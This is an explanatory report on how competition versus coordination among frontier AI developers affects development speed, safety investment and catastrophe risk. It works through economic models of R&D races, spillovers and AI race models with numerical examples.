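# Competitive and Coordinated AI Development: Effects on Speed, Safety Investment and Failure

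## What competing and coordinated AI development mean

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each has to divide a limited stock of chips, staff and time between making its next system more capable and working on safety. Safety work means testing systems, finding out why they misbehave, and building controls that stop them doing harm. Chips that are training a stronger model can't test the current one at the same time, so each developer worries that if it moves chips to safety, a rival will release a better model first.

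Many researchers think that this fear of being overtaken leads developers to invest too little in safety. Some people inside the industry agree. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Coordination, the alternative to open rivalry, is any arrangement in which developers together, or an authority over them, set the pace, the safety effort or the research plan. People disagree about whether coordination would slow the technology, increase safety work or change what goes wrong, partly because they use the word for very different things.

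### Races and the collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the worry that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they define a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. Suppose one company cuts its safety testing to gain a few weeks. Its rivals now expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. If they all cut by the same amount, they finish in the same order as they would have otherwise, but every system is riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if none cut testing, but each expects to gain by cutting its own.

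Invented scores for two companies can illustrate the incentive to cut safety work. If both keep up their safety work, each gets 3. If both cut it, each gets 1. If only one cuts it, that company gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company therefore scores one point more by cutting, whatever its rival does, so both cut and end up with 1. Now suppose that buyers can see which company cut its safety work and move to the careful one, so that cutting alone scores only 2. Keeping up safety work is then the better choice for any company that thinks its rival will more likely than not do the same. Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, which correspond to the parts of this example: confidence that the other company will keep up its safety work, and the scores for both keeping it up, keeping it up alone, cutting it alone and both cutting it.

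They also stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing in research. They admit that their argument depends on whoever comes first having at least a moderate advantage, which may not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Critics writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, go further, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. This is a better reason for companies not to race than for expecting that they won't, because companies act on what they expect to win and can still benefit from a small lead in a contest without an end.

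### The tradeoff between safety and capability

How much a race harms safety depends on the safety-capability tradeoff, which is the extent to which putting resources into safety slows improvement in what a system can do. In a made-up example, a developer divides 100 units of resources between safety and capability work. The number of months to the next milestone is 1,200 divided by the units used for capability work, and every 20 units used for safety work halve the risk of a serious failure.

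| Capability work | Safety work | Months to milestone | Risk of serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12 | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 15 | 20% |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 10% |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 5% |

These splits lie on a frontier, meaning that with this budget and these methods, the developer cannot lower the risk without waiting longer. Each percentage point of risk takes longer to remove as safety spending rises. The first 20 units spent on safety add three months and remove 20 percentage points of risk, while the last 20 add ten months and remove five. A developer with no rival might well settle on 20 months, but one whose rival will arrive in 14 months loses the lead by moving from the top row to the second.

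Real developers also spend part of their budgets on serving customers, which the table leaves out. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of rival developers, divides computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, and assumes shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent for a developer at full speed. The table also leaves out that stronger systems can be harder to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) represents this with one number, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent and safety spending stays the same. If that number is 0.5, a system that performs 10 percent better is about 5 percent less safe.

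Better methods move the frontier itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work), recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. If halving the risk took 10 units of safety work instead of 20, the 80/20 split would still take 15 months but carry a 10 percent risk. Coordination can change which row developers choose, but it changes the figures in the rows only if it also changes the research.

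Up to a point, safety work can lower risk without slowing development. Suppose that the first 10 units of safety work also catch faults that would have held up the developer's own engineers, and so cut the total time by a sixth. A 90/10 split then takes about 11 months, against 12 with no safety work, and the risk drops from 40 to 28 percent. Even a company that cared only about speed would do those 10 units. Further safety work adds time, and an 80/20 split takes 12.5 months. Customer demand for safe products can extend the range over which safety work benefits the company. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) points out that people would not pay much for a car without working brakes.

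But buyers pay for the safety they can see and benefit from. Askell and colleagues point out that few customers can judge how safe a complex AI system is, that the system may harm people who never bought it, and that a company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns. Market incentives therefore probably fall well short of addressing the worst risks, which are the ones that most worry advocates of coordination.

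The overlap also makes safety spending hard to measure. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, and which can make models both more accurate and more robust. The paper asks researchers to report both effects. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress by choosing metrics that rise with both. Safety and capability work can be hard to separate even when companies don't misrepresent it, because some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work at all. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A developer's reported safety budget can therefore include work it would have done anyway.

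### Five arrangements

"Coordination" covers how many developers there are, what they share, and who makes the decisions, and each of these can change independently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of open research questions, includes the question of whether an American national project would contain several distinct AI projects or be one "mega-project". Several teams could keep competing under one government authority, and independent companies could publish all their findings while each setting its own pace.

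| Arrangement | Developers | What they share | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Several | Nothing by agreement, though findings leak | Each developer |
| Shared safety standards | Several | Tests, audits, minimum precautions | Each developer |
| Common rule on pace | Several | One binding limit | An authority, or all developers jointly |
| Research consortium | Several | Some research and its costs | The members jointly for shared work, each developer for the rest |
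| Single project or state plan | One, or several under one authority | Potentially everything | The project's leaders or the state |

Shared safety standards already exist in a light form. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reported that the one-page pact calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not limit speed. A common rule would include both. In Gan's version, every developer may devote the same fixed share of its computing power to capability research, and the limit binds them all at once. Companies would not have to merge or share their findings. A promise by one company to slow down is weaker because it does not bind its rivals.

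In a research consortium, firms conduct some research together or share it, but remain rivals. The nearest current case at the frontier is the European Future AI Initiative. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), seven states and the European Commission are pooling public computing capacity with private investment to create a joint laboratory. A single project centralises the work much further, with one organisation doing all the frontier development in a country or group of countries. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) studies such a project under direct government control, and observes that leaving such a powerful technology to private companies departs from how states handled nuclear weapons and space exploration. Under a state plan, many organisations may still do the work, but officials assign their targets and resources.

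### Speed, safety investment and kinds of failure

Any of these arrangements could affect the speed of capability gains, the amount developers invest in safety, and the kinds of failure that follow. Speed here is measured by the time from one level of capability to the next. Safety investment covers money, staff, computing power and the weeks developers hold back a finished system to test it. It counts even if the safety research it funds does not work.

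These outcomes do not always move together. In Gan's scenario, requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 percent, leads developers to raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The race speeds up, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from an assumed 75 percent to 53.6 percent. The model may overstate the size of this response, because developers in it earn nothing from serving customers and stop doing so entirely. The direction is still plausible, since some developers will go faster if better safety makes speed less dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that speed and risk can move separately. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk in some markets and lowers it in others.

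A slower project is not always safer, because what the developer does with the extra time matters more than how much of it there is. Suppose that at one stage of development, using the system carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month. The risk is about 11 percent over one year and about 21 percent over two. A developer that stays at this stage for two years instead of one, and learns nothing about safety, nearly doubles the risk. If it instead does a year of safety research before entering the stage, and the research cuts the monthly risk by 64 percent (the effect of a year's work in Gan's scenario), the risk over one year at that stage is about 4 percent.

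People usually associate competition with hasty releases. OpenAI's 2019 summary imagines a company that deploys an image-recognition system widely after little in-house testing because it fears losing its niche. A single project has no domestic rival to fear, but also none whose different choices might expose its mistakes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless one could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. Some failures, such as a harmful concentration of power, would not be counted as accidents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a global project as a way to balance development against safety research, but also as a body that could become powerful compared with any of its member states.

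### What other industries can show

Nobody can yet compare these arrangements at the frontier of AI, because no coordinated frontier project has a track record. The European laboratory has over €1 billion in initial funding but should start work only in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The evidence has to come from models, experiments, and other fields where people have tried both rivalry and coordination: planned economies, research consortia, monopolies, crash programmes and regulated industries. Such comparisons can show how an arrangement works and where it tends to fail, but they are much weaker guides to how large the effect would be in AI.

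One obstacle to comparing AI with other industries is that AI developers share a catastrophic risk. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't abandon safety work is that regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures. A disaster with advanced AI could harm millions of outsiders and cause more damage than its developer could pay for. Evidence from medicines or aircraft may therefore understate how much competition would reduce safety in AI. Yet a shared danger also gives rivals a reason to cooperate that drug companies mostly lack. Nuclear power is probably a closer parallel to AI than medicine is. OpenAI recounts that after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry created and funded its own inspection body because one operator's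 accident had damaged them all.

AI development could also move much faster than the historical cases it is compared with. In Gan's scenario, developers go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field within 18 months, and they make the second half of that progress in about three months. Lawsuits, reputations and new regulations usually take years to change how a company behaves. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress makes the contest more like a game played once, in which nobody can punish a broken promise in the next round. The difference in speed also affects the evidence against coordination, since a weakness that took twenty years to appear in a planned economy may have little relevance to a project that lasts three years.

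AI developers also have rivals abroad, whereas most industries that economists study have a regulator with authority over all the main competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom on safety, but that this is hard to do beyond a sovereign state's borders. *Should there be just one western AI project?* expects a merger of western projects to reduce racing between them, but leaves open its effect on the race with China, which might speed up in response. Results from a closed national market will therefore tend to overstate how much coordination at home would slow AI down. Such coordination may even be intended to speed AI up. In December 2026 eight large European groups pledged to work together on AI, and Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quoted the French president,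 Emmanuel Macron, as saying that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate.

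## Economic theory on competition, cooperation and the speed of research

Europe's leaders hope that joint work will speed up AI, while many people who worry about racing hope that coordination will slow it down. Economists have debated the same question for other technologies since the 1940s, and their models support either outcome, depending on the conditions. In the classic models, research cuts production costs or wins a patent, and doing it quickly carries no safety risk, so the models isolate the effect of coordination on speed.

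### What an invention is worth to a monopolist

The best-known argument that monopoly slows research is that a monopolist gains less from an invention because it already earns a profit without it. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses a new method to competing firms. Suppose buyers want 20 − P units of a product at price P, and each unit costs 10 to make. Competing firms sell at cost, so they sell 10 units at a price of 10. An inventor who cuts the cost to 8 can charge them a royalty of up to 2 per unit and earn up to 20. A monopolist with the same buyers would already charge 15, sell 5 units and make a profit of 25. With the new method, it would charge 14, sell 6 units and make 36, so it would gain only 11, compared with the inventor's 20.

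Part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already had. If an invention cut the cost to zero, the inventor would earn 100, but the monopolist would gain only 75 because it was already earning 25. The monopolist's incentive is proportionally weakest for small improvements, where it is about half the inventor's because the monopolist sells about half as many units.

In Arrow's model, the monopolist is the only firm that can invent, because barriers keep others out. He considered a firm with a temporary lead that newcomers can overtake to be closer to competition. His argument therefore applies better to a single project that the law protects from rivals than to whichever AI company is ahead. It also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later reply to Arrow, shows that the ranking of monopoly and competition can reverse for new products.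 In its model, a firm that already sells the old product gains more from a new one than an outsider does, provided the new one is of higher quality. New AI systems are often both better products and cheaper ways of doing old tasks, so Arrow's result applies to them only in part.

Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) made the case for protecting companies from competition. When technology changes fast, he argued, companies will make long-term investments only if patents, secrecy, high prices or long contracts give them time to earn the money back. These practices look purely restrictive at any given moment, but he compared them to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster than they otherwise would. He also argued that large firms could raise money more easily and use methods that a crowd of small competitors could not.

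Schumpeter did not think protection always helps. He accepted that cartels covering the whole economy might stop all progress. He also thought that, outside public utilities, a single seller could generally keep its position for decades only if it did not behave like a monopolist. McCraw (2008), in *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition*, warns against reading him as an advocate of large firms, because his other books describe new firms forcing innovation on the economy.

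The two arguments can both be right. Arrow asked how much a firm protected from competition would gain from an invention, while Schumpeter asked whether an unprotected firm could afford to attempt one. A protected firm may well have less reason to innovate but more money to do it with. Arrow himself noted that a large company with many small projects in effect insures itself against the failure of any one of them.

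### Level rivals and laggards

Tougher competition can encourage some firms to innovate and discourage others. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) modelled industries of two firms that are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 10 and a laggard earns nothing. If level firms avoid undercutting each other, they earn 5 each, and pulling ahead is worth another 5. If they compete on price until neither earns anything, pulling ahead is worth 10. Level firms therefore do more research when competition is tougher, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect.

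By contrast, a laggard does less research when level firms compete hard with each other. Catching up then brings no immediate profit, only the chance to pull ahead later, whereas it would bring a profit of 5 if level firms competed less.

Which effect is larger depends on how many industries are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so most industries stay level and more competition speeds up research. When competition is fierce, one of two level firms soon pulls ahead, so most industries consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition slows research. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U.

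Aghion and colleagues found this curve in data on 311 firms listed in London, across 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked near the median industry, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5 percent of sales. Because innovation might itself have affected competition, they also used privatisations, the European single market and competition authorities' rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused, and the curve barely changed. When they replaced patents with research spending, for which they had much less data, the curve had the same shape but the result was not statistically significant.

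They also found more innovation, and a steeper curve, in industries whose firms were close in technology. A truce between developers who are nearly level should therefore slow research more than a truce between a leader and distant followers. The second kind of truce might even encourage the followers, since catching up would be more profitable. But the British firms were competing mainly for ordinary yearly profits, while AI developers may be competing for something closer to a single large prize.

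### Patent races

When the first firm to finish takes the whole reward, firms have a reason to hurry even if nobody else benefits much. Suppose an invention is worth 100 if it arrives at once and loses 10 for each year of delay. A laboratory costs 30 and has a constant chance of success at any moment, with an average wait of four years. With one laboratory, the invention is worth 60 on average, for a net gain of 30. A second laboratory cuts the average wait for the first success to two years and raises the average value to 80. That adds 20, which is less than the laboratory costs. But its owner has an even chance of winning the 80 and joins because the expected reward of 40 exceeds the cost of 30. The combined net gain falls from 30 to 20.

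Of the 40 that the newcomer expects, 20 comes from the invention arriving earlier and 20 comes from the first laboratory, whose expected winnings drop from 60 to 40. The second 20 is a contest incentive, meaning a gain from speed that comes only from taking the prize from someone else. Closing the second laboratory would leave more value overall, even though it would double the average wait for the invention.

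Some duplication is worth paying for because nobody knows in advance which laboratory will succeed. If each laboratory cost 15, two would be better than one, with a net gain of 50 rather than 45. But if nothing limited entry, firms would keep joining the race until there were six, and the net gain would fall to about 3. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* also finds, in a more general model, that uncertainty can justify some duplication but competition may produce too much.

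Firms in the example can only join or stay out, but in Loury's (1979) *Market Structure and Innovation* they also choose how much to spend. With more rivals, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Each firm also spends more than would be best for the group because it ignores the loss it imposes on the others.

In the model in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), competition in research speeds up the work, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition in selling existing products slows it down. They also found that a market can produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks. By risks they meant technical gambles on approaches that may not work, not danger to the public.

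*Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, by Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert, adds a planned economy to the comparison, using the case of natural resources. An ideal planner would introduce the new technology at the efficient date. Monopoly delays it past that date, and competition for patents can bring it too early. The model leaves out problems that real planners had, such as soft budget constraints, where the managers of a failing project expect the state to rescue it.

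Some races become less intense before they end. In Loury's model, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that when past research does count, a follower may give up even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has some way of jumping ahead. The leader can then take its time, so an agreement to slow down would change little.

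There is also reason to doubt that firms normally overinvest in research. Gilbert, in a survey of work on competition and research, cites evidence that research brings larger returns to society than to the firms that pay for it. If so, firms on the whole probably do too little research. The usual explanation is that they cannot keep their findings to themselves.

### When research leaks to rivals

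A spillover is the part of a firm's research gain that its rivals obtain without paying for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, contrasts the underinvestment caused by spillovers with the overinvestment caused by taking business from rivals. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models both effects together and derives the exact condition under which cooperation slows research.

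Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − Q, where Q is their combined output. A unit costs c to make before any research, and a − c is 10. If firm 1 does x₁ units of research, its own unit cost falls by x₁ and its rival's falls by βx₁, where β is the fraction of the research that leaks to the rival. The research costs x₁², so each further cost reduction is more expensive than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do and then compete on output.

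The way to solve the model is to start with output. If each firm picks the output that maximises its own profit given what the other produces, firm 1 makes

q₁ = [10 + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3

and earns a profit of q₁² − x₁². The x₂ term is the important one. The rival's research lowers firm 1's cost by β for every 1 that it takes off the rival's own cost. Firm 1's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so firm 1 gains 2β and loses 1. If less than half of the research leaks, the rival's research hurts firm 1. If more than half leaks, it helps.

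A firm that decides alone ignores what its research does to the other firm. It adds to its research until the last bit costs as much as it brings in, and since both firms do the same, each ends up with

x = 10(2 − β) / [9 − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

Firms that choose research to maximise their joint profit also count the effect on each other. This adds 2β − 1 to 2 − β, which makes 1 + β, and each firm does

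x = 10(1 + β) / [9 − (1 + β)²].

When β is 0.2, separate firms do about 2.6 units of research (18 / 6.84) and cooperating firms do about 1.6 (12 / 7.56). When β is 0.8, separate firms do about 1.8 (12 / 6.84) and cooperating firms do about 3.1 (18 / 5.76). The two formulas give the same result when β is 0.5. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also worked out what happens if the firms set output jointly, as a monopoly would.

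| Arrangement | Share that leaks (β) | Research per firm | Fall in unit cost | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Joint research decisions | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| Joint research and output decisions | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Separate firms | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Joint research decisions | 0.8 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| Joint research and output decisions | 0.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

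The closest thing in the model to the speed of progress is the fall in unit cost, including the part each firm gains from the other's research. When little research leaks to the rival, separate firms do some of their research to take sales from each other. Cooperating firms drop that part, and progress falls by about 40 percent. When most research leaks, separate firms do less of it because so much of the benefit goes to the rival. Cooperation removes that deterrent, and progress rises by nearly 80 percent.

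The results for firms that collude on output partly support Schumpeter. These firms keep more of the gain from research, so they do more of it than firms that cooperate on research alone. But buyers get less of the product, and colluding firms do less research than separate firms when little of it leaks to rivals. The original article got this last ranking backwards. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it and showed that colluding firms do more research than separate ones only when the spillover rate, β, exceeds about 0.41.

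### Sharing findings as well as budgets

The cooperating firms in the table agree on how much research to do, but the leakage between them, β, stays the same. According to the erratum, a consortium can also raise β for its members relative to outsiders, up to 1 if they merge their laboratories and share everything. Setting β to 1 in the cooperative formula gives 4 units of research per firm and a fall in unit cost of 8. For two firms that start with 20 percent leakage, the fall in unit cost would therefore shrink from 3.2 to 1.9 if they agreed only on budgets, but grow to 8 if they also pooled their results. Pooling would raise each firm's profit from about 12 to 20, which gives them a strong incentive to do it.

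This holds for equal firms. A firm with a clear lead would give up that lead by pooling its research, and only the record of real consortia can show how much rivals are willing to share. But the gain from pooling does not depend on the details of this model. Arrow had already argued that each decision about what to research next should draw on all available information, which would require a free flow of results that fully independent firms won't provide. Joint research also doesn't have to replace a firm's own. In the model of *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, firms do both, and each kind strengthens the other. Joint work makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total in that model, and the share grows with spillovers.

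Economic theory gives no general reason to expect coordination to slow research. A binding cap on capability work would do so by design, but a merger of closely matched rivals has opposing effects, since it ends the competition between them but also lets each use what the other knows. The outcome depends heavily on how much knowledge already leaks between AI developers, which may vary by stage of research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected basic research to leak more than product development. If that is true of AI, an agreement on how much basic research to do would tend to speed the field up, while a similar agreement on the last stages before a release would tend to slow it down.

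## Models of AI races: how rivalry changes speed and safety

Hurrying too much wastes a firm's money in a classic patent race, and in an AI race it may also cause a disaster that ruins both the firm and its rivals. This shared danger gives every developer some reason to be careful. Since 2013, researchers have built models to work out how much of that care remains when developers compete.

### Cutting safety to win

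Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

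If a team wins without causing a disaster, it gets 1 and each rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. Teams don't mind who wins when enmity is 0, but when it is 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth es more than letting a rival win, so the cut gains the team εes/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

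s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams choose full safety, while five choose 0.4 and face a 60 percent risk of disaster. The gain from cutting safety is the same however many teams there are, but the cost to each team falls, because a team that rarely wins rarely suffers from its own carelessness.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake, that team has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its expected payoff is at most s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety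 of 0.8, but one that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time.

Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that learn they are weak, or that a rival is close, cut safety to compensate, which raises the risk. The most capable team still wins in every case.

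Some of these findings reverse under other conditions. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 percent when they know only their own. The risk is still lowest, at 50 percent, when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

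*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) challenges the finding about knowledge more directly. In the original model, any lead guarantees victory. The paper adds luck, so a slightly better score makes a team only slightly more likely to win. Knowing everyone's position is then often safer than knowing only one's own, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. The original result holds only when small leads are close to decisive. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and finds that the risk grows as more of it comes from the losers, who tend to be weaker teams that take fewer safety precautions.

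Enmity depends partly on how the winner's gains are shared. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the original model under which the winner gives part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1 and developers pledge half the prize to causes they like better than a rival's success, counting such a donation as only 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. The leader also finishes later, even though the pledge doesn't restrict speed, because safety counts against a team's score. In this version the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed it, and the developers have to trust an extremely rich winner to pay.

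### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides a limited budget between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

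An invented example shows how this can happen. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 150 if there is one, whoever causes it. With two firms and a 20 percent risk, each firm expects 40 from the prize and a loss of 30 from catastrophe, a net gain of 10. With five firms and a 50 percent risk, each expects only 10 from the prize and a loss of 75. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that withdrew would give up the 10 and still face the danger from the other four. It therefore stays in unless its exit would bring the risk below about 43 percent. Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, gave the same reasoning in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. She said that firms are exposed to a catastrophe either way, so they may as well try to win.

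The critical number also determines whether extra resources for every firm raise or lower the risk, probably because it determines whether firms want AGI sooner or later. Below the critical number, firms want AGI soon. More resources bring it sooner anyway, so saving another month matters less to them and they put a larger share into safety. Above it, firms would prefer AGI to come later, so they put less into speed. When every firm has more resources, AGI is coming soon whatever any one of them does, so this restraint weakens and a larger share goes to speed. Limiting access to chips could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous and a crowded one safer.

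Nobody knows which side of the line today's handful of developers is on, because that depends on how likely and how harmful a catastrophe would be. The model offers an explanation for why some company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in going faster. A rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up, so a firm may want one out of self-interest. According to UChicago Harris, the economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

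### What a month of delay has to achieve

The race models so far give risks but no dates. Gan calculates both together, from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research and devote a fixed 5 percent to safety.

Slowing down gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to risky systems. To weigh the two effects, Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When all three developers put half their computing power into capability research, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. An extra month helps less when developers are already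 going slowly, so they slow down until the benefit of another month no longer outweighs the drawbacks.

Under a common rule, a month's delay causes only a small loss because every developer arrives a month later and their relative positions don't change. They only wait longer for the same rewards. Gan sets the loss from waiting, r, at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. A month of delay under a common rule is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

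Now suppose that developers decide separately but a lottery assigns the commercial prize, so nobody gains by arriving first. A developer that slows down alone still loses the full 0.25 percent, but it lowers the cumulative hazard by only a third as much as if all three slowed down. It also ignores the risk that its speed imposes on the others, which is called the hazard externality. With N developers, the threshold for accepting a month of delay rises to Nr, which is 0.75 percent for three developers.

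In a race, delay also costs a developer part of its chance at the prize. Suppose that each developer has a business worth 1 and that one of the three will win a further 3, so each expects 2 if there is no catastrophe. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a developer that falls a month behind sees its chance of the prize drop from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. That costs it 0.05, which is 2.5 percent of the 2 it expects. Adding the 0.25 percent for waiting gives 2.75 percent. Since the developer gets only a third of the usual reduction in hazard for this price, the hurdle is three times as high, at about 8.3 percent. In symbols, it is

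Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ, here 0.075, measures how much a month's head start matters, and π, here 0.5, is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The last term is the contest incentive, the same force that drives patent races.

| Arrangement | Hurdle (% a month) | Capability research (% of computing power) | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6% |
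| Three developers, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81% |

The common rule in this scenario is close to a halt on development. Development still finishes in under six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which makes it nearly 3,000 times larger by the end. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent.

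In the scenario, cutting the number of developers from three to two removes almost a third of the risk. Gan gives each added developer its own chips, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool, so similar conclusions about crowding follow from different assumptions. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each added developer adds its own danger, developers may respond to a new rival by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

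### Restraint, safety quotas and shared findings

A single careful developer reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A smaller cut, to 10 percent, lowers the risk to 68 percent if one developer makes it and to 52 percent if all three do.

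In Gan's model, when one developer holds back a little, the others slow down only if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses. If it is small, they speed up. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between the two. With more developers, the prize must be larger for rivals to slow down. It must be worth more than 3 times a developer's existing business when there are three developers, and more than 8 times when there are four. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is more encouraging. According to UChicago Harris, it implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

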